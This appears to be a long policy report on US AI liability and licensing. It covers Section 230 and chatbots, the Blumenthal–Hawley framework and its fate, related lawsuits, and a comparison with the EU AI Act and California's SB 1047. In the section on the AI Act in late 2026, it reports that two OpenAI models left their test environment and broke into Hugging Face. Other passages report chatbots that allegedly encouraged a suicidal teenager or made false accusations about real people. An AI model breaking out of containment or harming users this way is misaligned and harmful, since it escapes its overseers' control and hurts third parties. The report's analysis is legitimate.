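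In the third case, a social network user posts an AI-made picture of a neighbor stealing a package. If the user made the picture with someone else's software, the network only hosts it, and Section 230 applies as it would to a picture made in Photoshop. If the network supplied the image generator, it helped create the picture, though the user chose what to depict. According to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman has suggested that courts could treat the user and the model as "some kind of co-creators," a status without clear precedent.

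### The argument that chatbots are protected

The lawyer Jess Miers argued in March 2023 that Section 230 should cover ChatGPT. The Congressional Research Service quotes Miers as writing that the chatbot "is entirely driven by third-party input." It produces nothing until a user prompts it, and it draws its answers from text that other people wrote.

Two federal trial courts had accepted a related argument about search engines' autocomplete suggestions. They held that a suggestion linking someone's name to an embarrassing word showed only that other users and websites had made the connection. A language model also predicts likely words. An appeals court had likewise protected Facebook's system for choosing posts because the system applied the same objective criteria to all content. A model similarly uses the same process to write true and false statements.

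These comparisons are weak when a chatbot invents a libel. A suggested search term reflects what other people have typed, but a chatbot may state as fact something nobody has written. A process can also treat all content alike and still create something new, which was Gorsuch's point. Miers's case is stronger when the user supplies the harmful part, for example by asking a chatbot to turn a false accusation into a press release. Miers also told Reason it was hard to justify holding a company liable if a user deliberately got around reasonable safeguards.

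Others argued that Congress should protect AI regardless of what existing law meant. ITIF's *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023) urged Congress to extend the law to AI-generated content, arguing that a flood of lawsuits would otherwise stifle innovation. R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* warned that Hawley and Blumenthal's bill could stop "the next digital revolution before it starts." The AI industry has since grown enormously without any assurance that Section 230 covers it, which suggests that the protection was less essential than R Street believed.

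### What the bill would have done

The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 1993*, 2023) would have barred an online service from using Section 230 against a civil claim or criminal charge if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service. The bill defined generative AI as a system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data provided by a person.

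The bill would have made clear that Section 230 did not protect the company whose chatbot libeled the teacher. A search engine would have lost its protection even for an AI summary that accurately repeated a web page. A social network would have kept its protection when it hosted a picture that a user had made with AI, because the network itself had not used AI. It would have lost that protection if its own generator had made the picture.

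The bill's weakness was the phrase "involves the use," which, unlike the courts' existing test, did not require the AI to have contributed to the harm. In December 2023, the technology policy group TechFreedom organized a letter of concern with allies ranging from the American Civil Liberties Union to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. The R Street Institute, which also signed, published the letter's warning that the bill's definition could cover autocomplete, autocorrect and perhaps spellcheckers.

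If a customer had used a review site's autocorrect while writing the false accusation against the chef, the chef's lawyer could have argued that the case involved the site's use of generative AI. A judge might well have rejected this, since the software only fixed the spelling, but the site would still have had to pay lawyers to argue the point. The letter used a judge's phrase, "death by ten thousand duck-bites," to describe the cost of many such cases.

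The bill would have kept Section 230's protection for services that remove objectionable material in good faith, even if AI had chosen what to remove. But a network whose AI filter missed a libelous post might have lost its protection for leaving the post up, while a network with no filter would still have been protected. This would have given companies a reason not to use AI for moderation. The senators could have avoided most of these problems by limiting the bill to claims that the AI's own output was unlawful.

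### Cruz blocks the bill

On December 13, 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. According to the Congressional Record (2023), he described a chatbot that had asked a user, "If you wanted to die, why didn't you do it sooner?" The user later killed himself. Hawley said almost 30 percent of young people had used generative AI to deal with anxiety or mental health issues. He wanted parents to be able to sue AI companies as customers had sued Johnson & Johnson, which he said had stopped putting asbestos in baby powder after the lawsuits.

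Hawley's argument was partly inconsistent. He said that if a chatbot told a child to commit suicide, the parents could do nothing in court because the company had immunity. But he also said he had asked technology companies' witnesses that year whether Section 230 covered their AI, and all of them had said no. If they were right, the parents could already sue. In that case, the bill would have held the companies to their answer, but it would not have removed a barrier to suing.

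Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, agreed that Section 230 was too broad and that technology companies were harming children. He objected to the bill partly because his committee had not debated it, heard testimony on it or held a markup. He also feared for America's lead over China in AI. He said American AI startups had attracted more than $38 billion that year, over 14 times as much as Chinese ones.

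Cruz wanted a narrower change to Section 230, like the one Congress had made for websites that profited from sex trafficking. That bill had 70 cosponsors in the Senate and passed there with two votes against. He also wanted to remove immunity from large companies when they censored speech, a concern about social media that had little to do with chatbots.

Hawley reminded Cruz of his earlier suggestion to let people sue technology companies instead of looking for a thousand ways to regulate them. Cruz said he was still open to targeted liability, but not to "simply unleashing trial lawyers" on every company working on AI.

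His procedural complaint was fair, because senators could have fixed the wording about "use" in a markup. His warning about trial lawyers was weaker, because the bill would not have given anyone new grounds to sue. The bill never left the Commerce Committee and lapsed in January 2025.

### What a right to sue would have added

The bill would only have removed a defense, though Senator Josh Hawley's office said at its introduction that it would "empower Americans harmed by generative AI models to sue." A person suing an AI company would still have needed a cause of action, a type of claim the law recognizes, and would have had to prove that the company caused the harm and that the harm deserved compensation.

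Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI in June 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without relying on Section 230, so Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would not have changed the result. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person could have taken the answer as fact, and that OpenAI's extensive efforts to reduce such errors showed it had not been careless.

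The framework's private right of action could have done more, because Congress would have been creating a claim. Congress could have decided whether a person had to prove carelessness, and who was responsible when one company built a model and another sold it. It could also have set a fixed payment for harms that are hard to price. For example, a voter sent by a chatbot to a polling place that does not exist may lose the chance to vote but have no financial loss to prove in court. Federal credit reporting law already takes a similar approach, letting a consumer recover between $100 and $1,000 for a willful violation without proving a larger loss.

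Even Congress could not have let people sue in federal court without a concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a 2021 case under the credit reporting law, 8,185 people sued because a company's files wrongly flagged them as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses recover damages for the false flags, because the others had not suffered a concrete harm. The First Amendment would also have limited an AI law. It requires a public figure who sues for defamation to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true.

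A new federal right would have been most useful where state law was unclear or gave people no claim. Hawley has since backed broader liability bills meant to fill this gap.

### How courts have treated AI lawsuits since 2023

The most important early ruling came in a case like the one Hawley had described to the Senate. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024, moments after telling a Character.AI chatbot imitating a *Game of Thrones* character that he would "come home right now," according to her complaint. Garcia also alleged that the company had programmed its chatbots to present themselves as real people, including a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover.

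Character.AI and Google, its business partner, argued that the chatbots' output was constitutionally protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reported that she thought the companies had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" were speech. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* noted that she did not make a final decision on whether they were.

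Conway did not rule on Section 230 either, and Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI had not raised it as a defense. She treated the chatbot as a product, so Garcia could argue that the company had designed it badly or failed to warn of its dangers. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* suggested that treating chatbots as products could weaken future Section 230 defenses, because the law protects online services. The companies settled with Garcia in 2026, and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. As a result, no jury or appeals court tested Conway's approach in those cases.

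Lawyers suing social media companies have also focused on how products work, even though Section 230 clearly protects those companies from claims over users' posts. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against the companies in cases about harm to children, as Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* (2026) reported. After a trial judge denied Meta immunity, the company tried to appeal immediately, but a federal appeals court dismissed the appeal in August. *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026) held that a company denied immunity generally has to wait until the case ends to appeal. If AI companies invoke Section 230, they may have to go through an expensive trial before an appeals court considers that defense.

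Google had a good opportunity to raise Section 230 when Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued it for defamation in October 2025. Starbuck listed 22 false statements by Google's AI, including that he had a criminal record and had sexually abused a minor. Google did not cite Section 230 when it asked a Delaware court to dismiss the case. It argued only that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, damages, or knowing or reckless falsehood.

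Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, rejected all three arguments in July. Starbuck said he had written to Google's legal department twice before the AI generated the statements, which could help him prove that Google knew about the problem. The judge distinguished the case from that of Walters, who lost only after both sides had gathered evidence. Delaware requires very little of a plaintiff at this early stage. Adams even accepted, for the moment, the AI-generated statement that the AI had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users, though Starbuck still has to prove his case.

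States have also begun to sue AI chatbot companies, starting with Kentucky's case against Character.AI in January 2026. Section 230 is a poor defense when a state accuses a company of misleading the public about its chatbot's safety, because the claim concerns the company's own statements about its product. If a state sues over what the chatbot told someone, the defense would depend on whether a court treated the chatbot's words as the company's own, a question the 2023 bill would have settled.

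## How does the framework compare with the EU AI Act and California's SB 1047?

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework would have gone further than both the EU AI Act and California's SB 1047 if its licenses required official approval before a model's release, but it is too vague to show how much further. Neither of the other two created a general license for frontier models. The EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, lets companies release these models without waiting for an official's approval. SB 1047, a bill covering the largest models, would also have allowed this. California's legislature passed it the same month, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

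The AI Act mostly regulates uses. It bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk uses such as scoring exams and sorting job applications, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. It also sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models.

SB 1047 covered only very large models and the most severe harms they might cause. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It excludes harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

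| | The framework (2023) | EU AI Act (December 2026) | SB 1047 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers coverage** | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and high-risk uses | Listed high-risk uses; general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable | Training that takes more than 10^26 operations and costs more than $100 million; also some expensive fine-tuning |
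| **Permission before training** | Unclear | No | No, but the developer must first have security, a shutdown method and a safety protocol |
| **Permission before release** | Apparently a license for the company | No for general-purpose models; a conformity check for high-risk uses | No, but the developer must not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| **Tests** | A testing program, with no pass mark | Evaluations of the most capable models, including attempts to make them misbehave | The developer's own tests for critical harm, in enough detail for others to repeat |
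| **Audits** | By the oversight body | No yearly outside audit of general-purpose models, but the Commission can evaluate them | Yearly, by an independent auditor, from 2026 |
| **Incident reports** | Required, with no deadline | "Without undue delay" | Within 72 hours |
| **Open-weight models** | Not mentioned | Exempt from some paperwork, unless they are among the most capable | Covered, but with no duty to shut down copies outside the developer's control |
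| **Enforcer** | The oversight body, perhaps with state attorneys general | The EU's AI Office for general-purpose models; mainly national authorities for high-risk uses | California's attorney general |
| **Penalties** | Not specified | For general-purpose models, up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, then up to 30 percent |
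| **Can individuals sue?** | Yes | The Act gives no right to damages, but anyone can complain to the AI Office | No, apart from employees punished for reporting problems |

### Where Europe requires approval

The closest thing to a license in the AI Act is the conformity assessment, in which a company shows that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the company does the assessment itself. A company that makes software for ranking job applicants, for example, would check its own product and paperwork, sign a declaration and start selling.

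Outside assessors have a role in two areas: AI in certain regulated products and AI that uses biometric data to identify or categorize people. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, explains that only designated bodies can carry out these assessments. The European Commission is responsible for assessing some systems before sale. An assessor can keep a product off the market by refusing a certificate, so certification is a form of advance permission.

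Facial recognition falls into the second area and was also the senators' example of a high-risk use. A startup selling software that picks faces out of a crowd would have needed a license under the framework. In Europe it will need a conformity assessment, possibly by a third party, and the Act bans some versions of the product, including databases built by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet. SB 1047 would not have affected the startup because its model would be far too small.

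The EU AI Act requires the developer of a frontier model to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model meets, or will meet, the test for "systemic risk" (Article 52, as published by the law firm Hannes Snellman). The Act uses this term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The developer doesn't have to wait for an answer. It must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents (*Article 55*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu). It can use an approved code of practice to show compliance.

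According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may still request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model after its release. The framework gave its oversight body no recall power, so European officials have a clearer way to remove a dangerous model, although they cannot make a developer wait for approval.

### California's reliance on the developer

SB 1047 would have applied earlier than the EU's rules, before a developer began training a model. The developer would have needed protection against theft, a way to shut down the model promptly, and a written safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to describe the developer's tests and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The developer would have had to publish a copy, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed, and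 the attorney general could have asked for the full version.

Under SB 1047, a company would not have needed government approval for its safety protocol. It would have tested the model, decided whether the risk was reasonable and released it. Within 30 days after the release, it would have had to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance. The bill's nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations and guidance but would not have reviewed individual models.

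Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued a company that released a model with an unreasonable risk, and a judge would have decided whether the company had taken reasonable care. The bill told courts to consider how the company's protocol compared with those of similar developers. The standard could therefore have risen as the industry improved, without a new law, but it would have been hard to blame one company if every developer's precautions were equally poor.

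SB 1047 was stricter than the framework in that it prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable danger, while the framework required a testing program but no particular test result. SB 1047 also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, which the framework did not. This requirement was a milder form of the data center license that Microsoft wanted.

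### GPT-4 under the three sets of rules

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training compute when it released the model, so comparing the framework's GPT-4 example with the other two thresholds requires an estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, puts the figure at about 2 × 10^25 operations.

The estimate relies on unofficial reports that OpenAI used some 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Each chip can do at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second, and the reports suggest OpenAI got about a third of that in practice. Taking 34 percent and 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds:

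25,000 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.34 × (8.2 × 10^6) ≈ 2.2 × 10^25

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Article 51* shows that the 2026 amendments did not change this threshold. GPT-4's training took about twice that many operations, so the presumption would apply. OpenAI could contest the presumption by showing that the model's abilities did not present a systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. GPT-4 predates the rules, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into compliance.

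SB 1047 covered a model only if its training compute exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. GPT-4 clearly misses the compute condition, since Epoch's estimate of its total is about a fifth of the threshold. It might have met the cost condition. The 57 million chip-hours given above would cost $57 million at $1 an hour, but $82 million to $234 million at the $1.44 to $4.10 that Kapoor and Narayanan used in 2023 for the same type of chip.

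| | Threshold | GPT-4, at about 2 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| **The framework** | None, but GPT-4 is the example | Covered |
| **EU AI Act** | 10^25 operations | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| **SB 1047** | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Not covered |

The most capable models have since exceeded both thresholds. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 50 times the EU's threshold and five times California's. The leading models of 2026 are very probably above 10^26 too, but it is hard to be more exact because developers seldom publish their training compute and can improve a model without increasing it.

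A new law would therefore cover today's leading developers whether it used the EU's threshold or SB 1047's, but the choice would affect which other developers it covered. The EU's threshold covers more developers as training gets cheaper, unless the Commission raises it, which it can do without a new act of the European Parliament. SB 1047 allowed a state agency to revise the compute threshold each year but kept the condition that training cost more than $100 million, adjusted for inflation. As computing became cheaper, that condition would have excluded more and more models as capable as those that first worried legislators.

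Hawley and Blumenthal moved to the higher threshold in their 2025 bill, which applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, Nextgov/FCW reported. The bill would therefore not cover the model they had used as their example two years earlier.

### Open models

The EU exempts open-source developers from some paperwork unless their models pose systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. Developers of open frontier models therefore benefit little from the exemption. The Commission's power to request a recall would also be less effective for these models, because downloaded copies would stay in use.

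The final text of SB 1047 required a developer to shut down only the copies of a model it controlled, which avoided the problem critics had feared, that the shutdown requirement would make open release impossible. Anyone else who spent more than $10 million on further training, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, would have become responsible for the new version.

Publishing the weights would still have been a legal risk. Before release, the original developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would enable critical harm, and its tests had to consider what people might do by modifying the model. If a model could help make a weapon and anyone could cheaply remove its safeguards, the developer would have had trouble defending the release. Apparently because of a drafting error, the definition of a derivative, read literally, left out copies fine-tuned for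 less than $10 million, which is how most people would remove the safeguards.

### Fines and lawsuits

The EU could fine a developer with annual revenue of €10 billion up to €300 million. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the limit for a company of that size as 3 percent of worldwide revenue. If the developer had spent $500 million on computing for one model, SB 1047 would have capped the fine at $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one.

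California's penalty also applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a company had skipped its yearly audit and no such harm or threat had resulted, the attorney general could have sought a court order but not this penalty. SB 1047 was therefore much closer to a liability law than to a license, and it also let the attorney general seek damages, including punitive damages.

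The framework was the only one of the three that would have given injured people a new right to sue. SB 1047 left them with their existing claims under other laws. In Europe, anyone can complain to the AI Office about suspected violations in its area (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). But a complaint does not bring compensation, so injured Europeans have to rely on other law, including a new directive on defective products that covers software sold from December 9, 2026.

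### How demanding the framework was

If the framework's licenses required government approval to operate, and not just registration, it was the most demanding of the three for frontier developers. They would also have faced audits by the licensing agency and private lawsuits. The framework would have covered GPT-4, while SB 1047 would have applied only to models trained with at least about five times as much compute.

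The framework more likely required licenses, but if companies only had to register, it was probably milder than the EU's rules for the same models. Companies would have filed information and maintained four programs, much as the EU requires notice, evaluations and incident reports, but without the EU's stated fines or its power to pull a model from the market.

The framework set no deadlines or penalties, so those cannot be compared. SB 1047, at about 25 pages, specified most such details, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that praised the framework, wrote in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* that any bill based on it would also need specific criteria for which systems required a license.

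The EU AI Act has the broadest rules of the three for companies that don't develop frontier models. It covers employers, banks and schools that use AI, and it bans certain products for which the framework would at most have required a license.

### The AI Act in late 2026

The part of the AI Act that most resembles licensing, its rules for listed high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, does not apply yet. These rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, and set August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament and Council said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Gao reported that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member countries had told the Commission about their single contact points for enforcement, which had been due the previous August.

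An American licensing agency might also have had trouble getting ready in time. The EU could delay its requirements while products stayed on sale, but if a law bans unlicensed models and the agency isn't ready to issue licenses, nobody can lawfully release a model.

The amendments also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026. In their framework, Blumenthal and Hawley had asked Congress to prohibit both kinds of material.

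The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Three weeks later, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents.

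One incident that year showed how much the system depends on the companies. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had gone outside their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao reported that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about this from a company blog post. An open letter from three organizations, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, urged the EU to develop its own ways to check developers' claims about their compute and test results. According to Uuk, the letter argued that the strictest duties still depend on the developers' own declarations. A license would not remove that problem, because an agency also has to check what an applicant tells it.

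### The veto and the narrower state laws

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. It would have exempted a small model making medical or hiring decisions but imposed strict rules on a very large one doing harmless work. In his veto message, he also warned that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

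He was right about the gap, but it is a better reason to regulate high-risk uses as well as the largest models, as the framework did, than to leave those models unregulated.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also relies on size. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its main duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. This suggests that the burden of SB 1047's requirements mattered to him at least as much as how it determined which models to cover.

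SB 53 mostly requires openness. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. The enacted law leaves out SB 1047's yearly audits, its shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, so a developer can comply with a weak safety plan if it is honest about the plan and follows it.

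New York similarly retreated, but within a single bill. The version of the RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53. The revised version drops the ban on release and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It keeps a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

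New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but a draft federal bill could override three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

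## Why did the framework never become law?

Blumenthal and Hawley did not turn the framework into a bill before the 118th Congress ended in January 2025, so the Senate had nothing to vote on. A bill would probably have failed anyway, because it would have gone to a committee on which neither senator sat, needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and then had to pass the Republican-controlled House.

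### Sixteen months without a bill

In September 2023, Blumenthal said that "there will be regulation" and that only its timing and form were in question, according to IAPP's *Dual US Senate hearings continue work toward AI regulation*. He wanted to introduce legislation by the end of the year.

The framework had not become law by the end of 2023. That December, Hawley took his and Blumenthal's separate Section 230 bill to the Senate floor, where Cruz blocked it.

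In 2024 the subcommittee held three more AI hearings, each on a narrower subject than a licensing law. The first, on January 10, was about journalism. The Senate Judiciary Committee listed Roger Lynch, chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, among the witnesses. TIME's *Experts Warn Congress of Dangers AI Poses to Journalism* (2024) reported testimony that AI was hurting local news, causing disputes over intellectual property and spreading misinformation. Hawley asked what ordinary people could do to protect their work and data from AI companies.

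The April 16 hearing was about election deepfakes. In January, thousands of people in New Hampshire had received phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Blumenthal said Congress had bipartisan bills "ready to go, right now." He named a ban on deceptive political deepfakes, the NO FAKES Act on digital copies of people, and the Section 230 bill. His opening statement did not mention licensing. Hawley agreed with everything Blumenthal said and asked the leaders of both parties to schedule votes.

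On September 17 the subcommittee heard from four people who had worked at or helped govern leading AI companies. They gave the senators better evidence for outside oversight than the executives had. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, said weak security would at times have let him or hundreds of other employees steal the company's most advanced models. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board set up to coordinate the two companies. No outside body had the power to enforce the companies' internal rules, but a licensing agency could have been given it.

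By then the framework was a year old, but Blumenthal still called it "a draft framework" and invited suggestions for improving it (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Saunders endorsed its oversight body, and David Evan Harris, who had worked on AI safety at Meta, endorsed its licensing. Blumenthal thanked his supporters but said he would not hold them to backing the bill, "because the text is important." He hoped to have the text "very, very shortly."

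Even Harris, a witness who had studied the framework and publicly supported it, was still waiting for legislative language and had just said he was looking forward to seeing it. If a draft was circulating among Senate staff, the sponsors did not release it, and they introduced nothing based on the framework before the Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

Other senators wrote AI bills in the same period. In November 2023, John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar introduced one that would have required companies to self-certify that their highest-impact systems met federal standards. A group led by Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, published its own framework on extreme AI risks in April 2024 and introduced a bill that December. Sixteen months was enough time to write an AI bill, so something other than a lack of time held up the Blumenthal–Hawley framework.

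### Why the senators had no text

The most likely obstacle was that Blumenthal and Hawley had not decided what a company would have to show to get a license. Kennedy exposed the problem in September 2024 when he asked, "What good is licensing going to do?" Harris compared it to law and medicine, where people who break their profession's code can lose the right to practice. When Kennedy asked what an AI code should contain, Harris said AI systems should be unable to harm people, should not discriminate and should not give incorrect advice that causes harm.

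Almost any chatbot would fail that test. Kennedy had asked Altman for a specific list of tests in May 2023, and 16 months later the subcommittee still had no such list.

The other witnesses did not agree on what should take its place. Saunders wanted extra requirements once tests showed that a model had certain dangerous capabilities. Toner recommended six measures, including independent audits, whistleblower protections and clearer liability, but not licensing. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, thought the government should set goals and require developers to show they had met them, without dictating how they built their systems. Blumenthal liked Toner's phrase "light touch" but told the witnesses, "We won't all agree on what a light touch is." He still hoped to develop criteria for judging whether an AI system was "safe and effective," the standard the FDA applies to drugs.

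Setting a compute threshold was less of an obstacle. In September 2023, Quartz's *US lawmakers want regulations for high-risk AI models* noted it was unclear which models would fall below the capability threshold OpenAI had suggested. But in October the Biden administration set a threshold of 10^26 operations for reporting requirements, and California legislators used the same number in SB 1047. Blumenthal and Hawley could have used it too, as they did in 2025.

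Even after choosing a threshold, an agency would still have needed to decide when to refuse a license. The bill Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 suggests that this was the harder question. It would require developers to submit information to an evaluation program and bar them from deploying a model until they complied, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). The energy secretary would then send Congress yearly recommendations for federal oversight. The senators were able to write a bill once they put testing first and left the permanent rules for later.

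The two sponsors also cared about different parts of the framework. In May 2023, Hawley told Marcus and the other witnesses that he preferred lawsuits to an agency, and he returned to that theme in later public remarks. When he asked the Senate to pass the Section 230 bill in December, he said, "It doesn't contain regulation," according to Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*, even though he had proposed a licensing agency three months earlier. In January 2024, he spoke about people being able to "vindicate their rights," according to his office's *Hawley Calls on Congress to Protect Americans’ Work Products & Images* (2024). In April, he wanted people to be able to sue companies that produced or hosted illegal sexual images, according to his office's *Hawley Urges Senate Leadership to Protect Americans and U.S. Elections* (2024).

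Blumenthal continued to list licensing and an independent oversight body among his goals. But in September 2024 he called enforcement "absolutely key" for himself and, he thought, for Hawley. Lawsuits were the easiest part of the framework for the two senators to agree on and draft. The Section 230 bill would have removed a defense against lawsuits without requiring anyone to define a safe model or design an agency.

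The record supports a difference in priorities between Hawley and Blumenthal, but it contains no public disagreement between them over the framework's text. Hawley had proposed licensing under his own name in June 2023, before the framework existed. At the September 2024 hearing, he praised Blumenthal's leadership and said he had little to add to Blumenthal's opening statement, which listed licensing first. The next year, he cosponsored a bill with mandatory federal evaluation.

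President Biden's executive order is a weaker explanation. He signed it on October 30, 2023, about seven weeks after the framework came out. It used the Defense Production Act to require developers to tell the government when they were training models above the 10^26 threshold, how they protected those models and the results of their safety tests. The administration then set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST. By the September 2024 hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the institute access to their models before and after release.

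The order therefore did some of what the framework called for, and senators who preferred to wait could cite it. But a president cannot create a licensing agency or a new right to sue without Congress, and Biden said at the signing that Congress still had to act. The institute's testing was also voluntary. Toner welcomed it but expected much of it to happen in private, making it hard for outsiders to judge.

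Little evidence suggests that the order made the sponsors less eager. Neither mentioned it when opening the April and September hearings, and both argued that Congress was running out of time. But the order may have hurt them by tying federal oversight of frontier models to a Democratic president in an election year. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order.

### The committee and the majority leader

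A licensing bill would probably have gone to the Commerce Committee, where the Senate had sent Blumenthal and Hawley's Section 230 bill. In December, Cruz objected that Hawley was bypassing the committee. He said it had already approved 22 bills in that Congress and offered to work with Hawley on the Section 230 bill.

The Senate Commerce Committee was also interested in licensing. Participants in its July 2024 hearing on privacy discussed whether the United States should have an independent AI agency and a licensing regime, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Blumenthal and Hawley could hold hearings on their framework in the Judiciary Committee, but Commerce would probably have decided whether it advanced.

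Meanwhile, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, was running a separate process with three other senators. Their Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group held nine private forums with more than 150 experts in the fall of 2023. Hawley refused to attend the first, on September 13, objecting that the Senate was taking private advice from the companies it was supposed to regulate. The forums covered "privacy and liability" and "safeguarding against AI risks" in separate sessions, while the framework would have covered liability and safety in a single law.

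The group published its conclusions as a roadmap on May 15, 2024. It wrote that AI did not fit within any one committee's jurisdiction, and it left writing legislation to the committees. It also left them to consider whether AI developers and the businesses using their products should be accountable for harm, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024). The group asked for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defense but did not call for a licensing agency.

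The roadmap also backed several bills by number, such as the CREATE AI Act (S. 2714), which would have given researchers access to shared computing. The framework had no bill number or legislative text, so senators who liked it had nothing to cosponsor or vote for.

Schumer said the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan," according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*. He met the committee chairs and urged them to send AI bills to the full Senate, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*. The law firm Mintz judged in *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda Calling for $32 Billion* (2024) that comprehensive AI legislation remained unlikely in that Congress.

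None of this shows that Schumer tried to stop the framework. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript of the September 2023 hearing, Blumenthal thanked him for being "very supportive" and called Durbin's support invaluable. Schumer's forums also didn't prevent Blumenthal and Hawley from writing a bill, since Thune and Klobuchar introduced theirs while the forums were still going on. The forums and the roadmap mattered more to the bill's prospects, because they took up the eight months when interest in the subject was highest and ended in a plan for many small bills.

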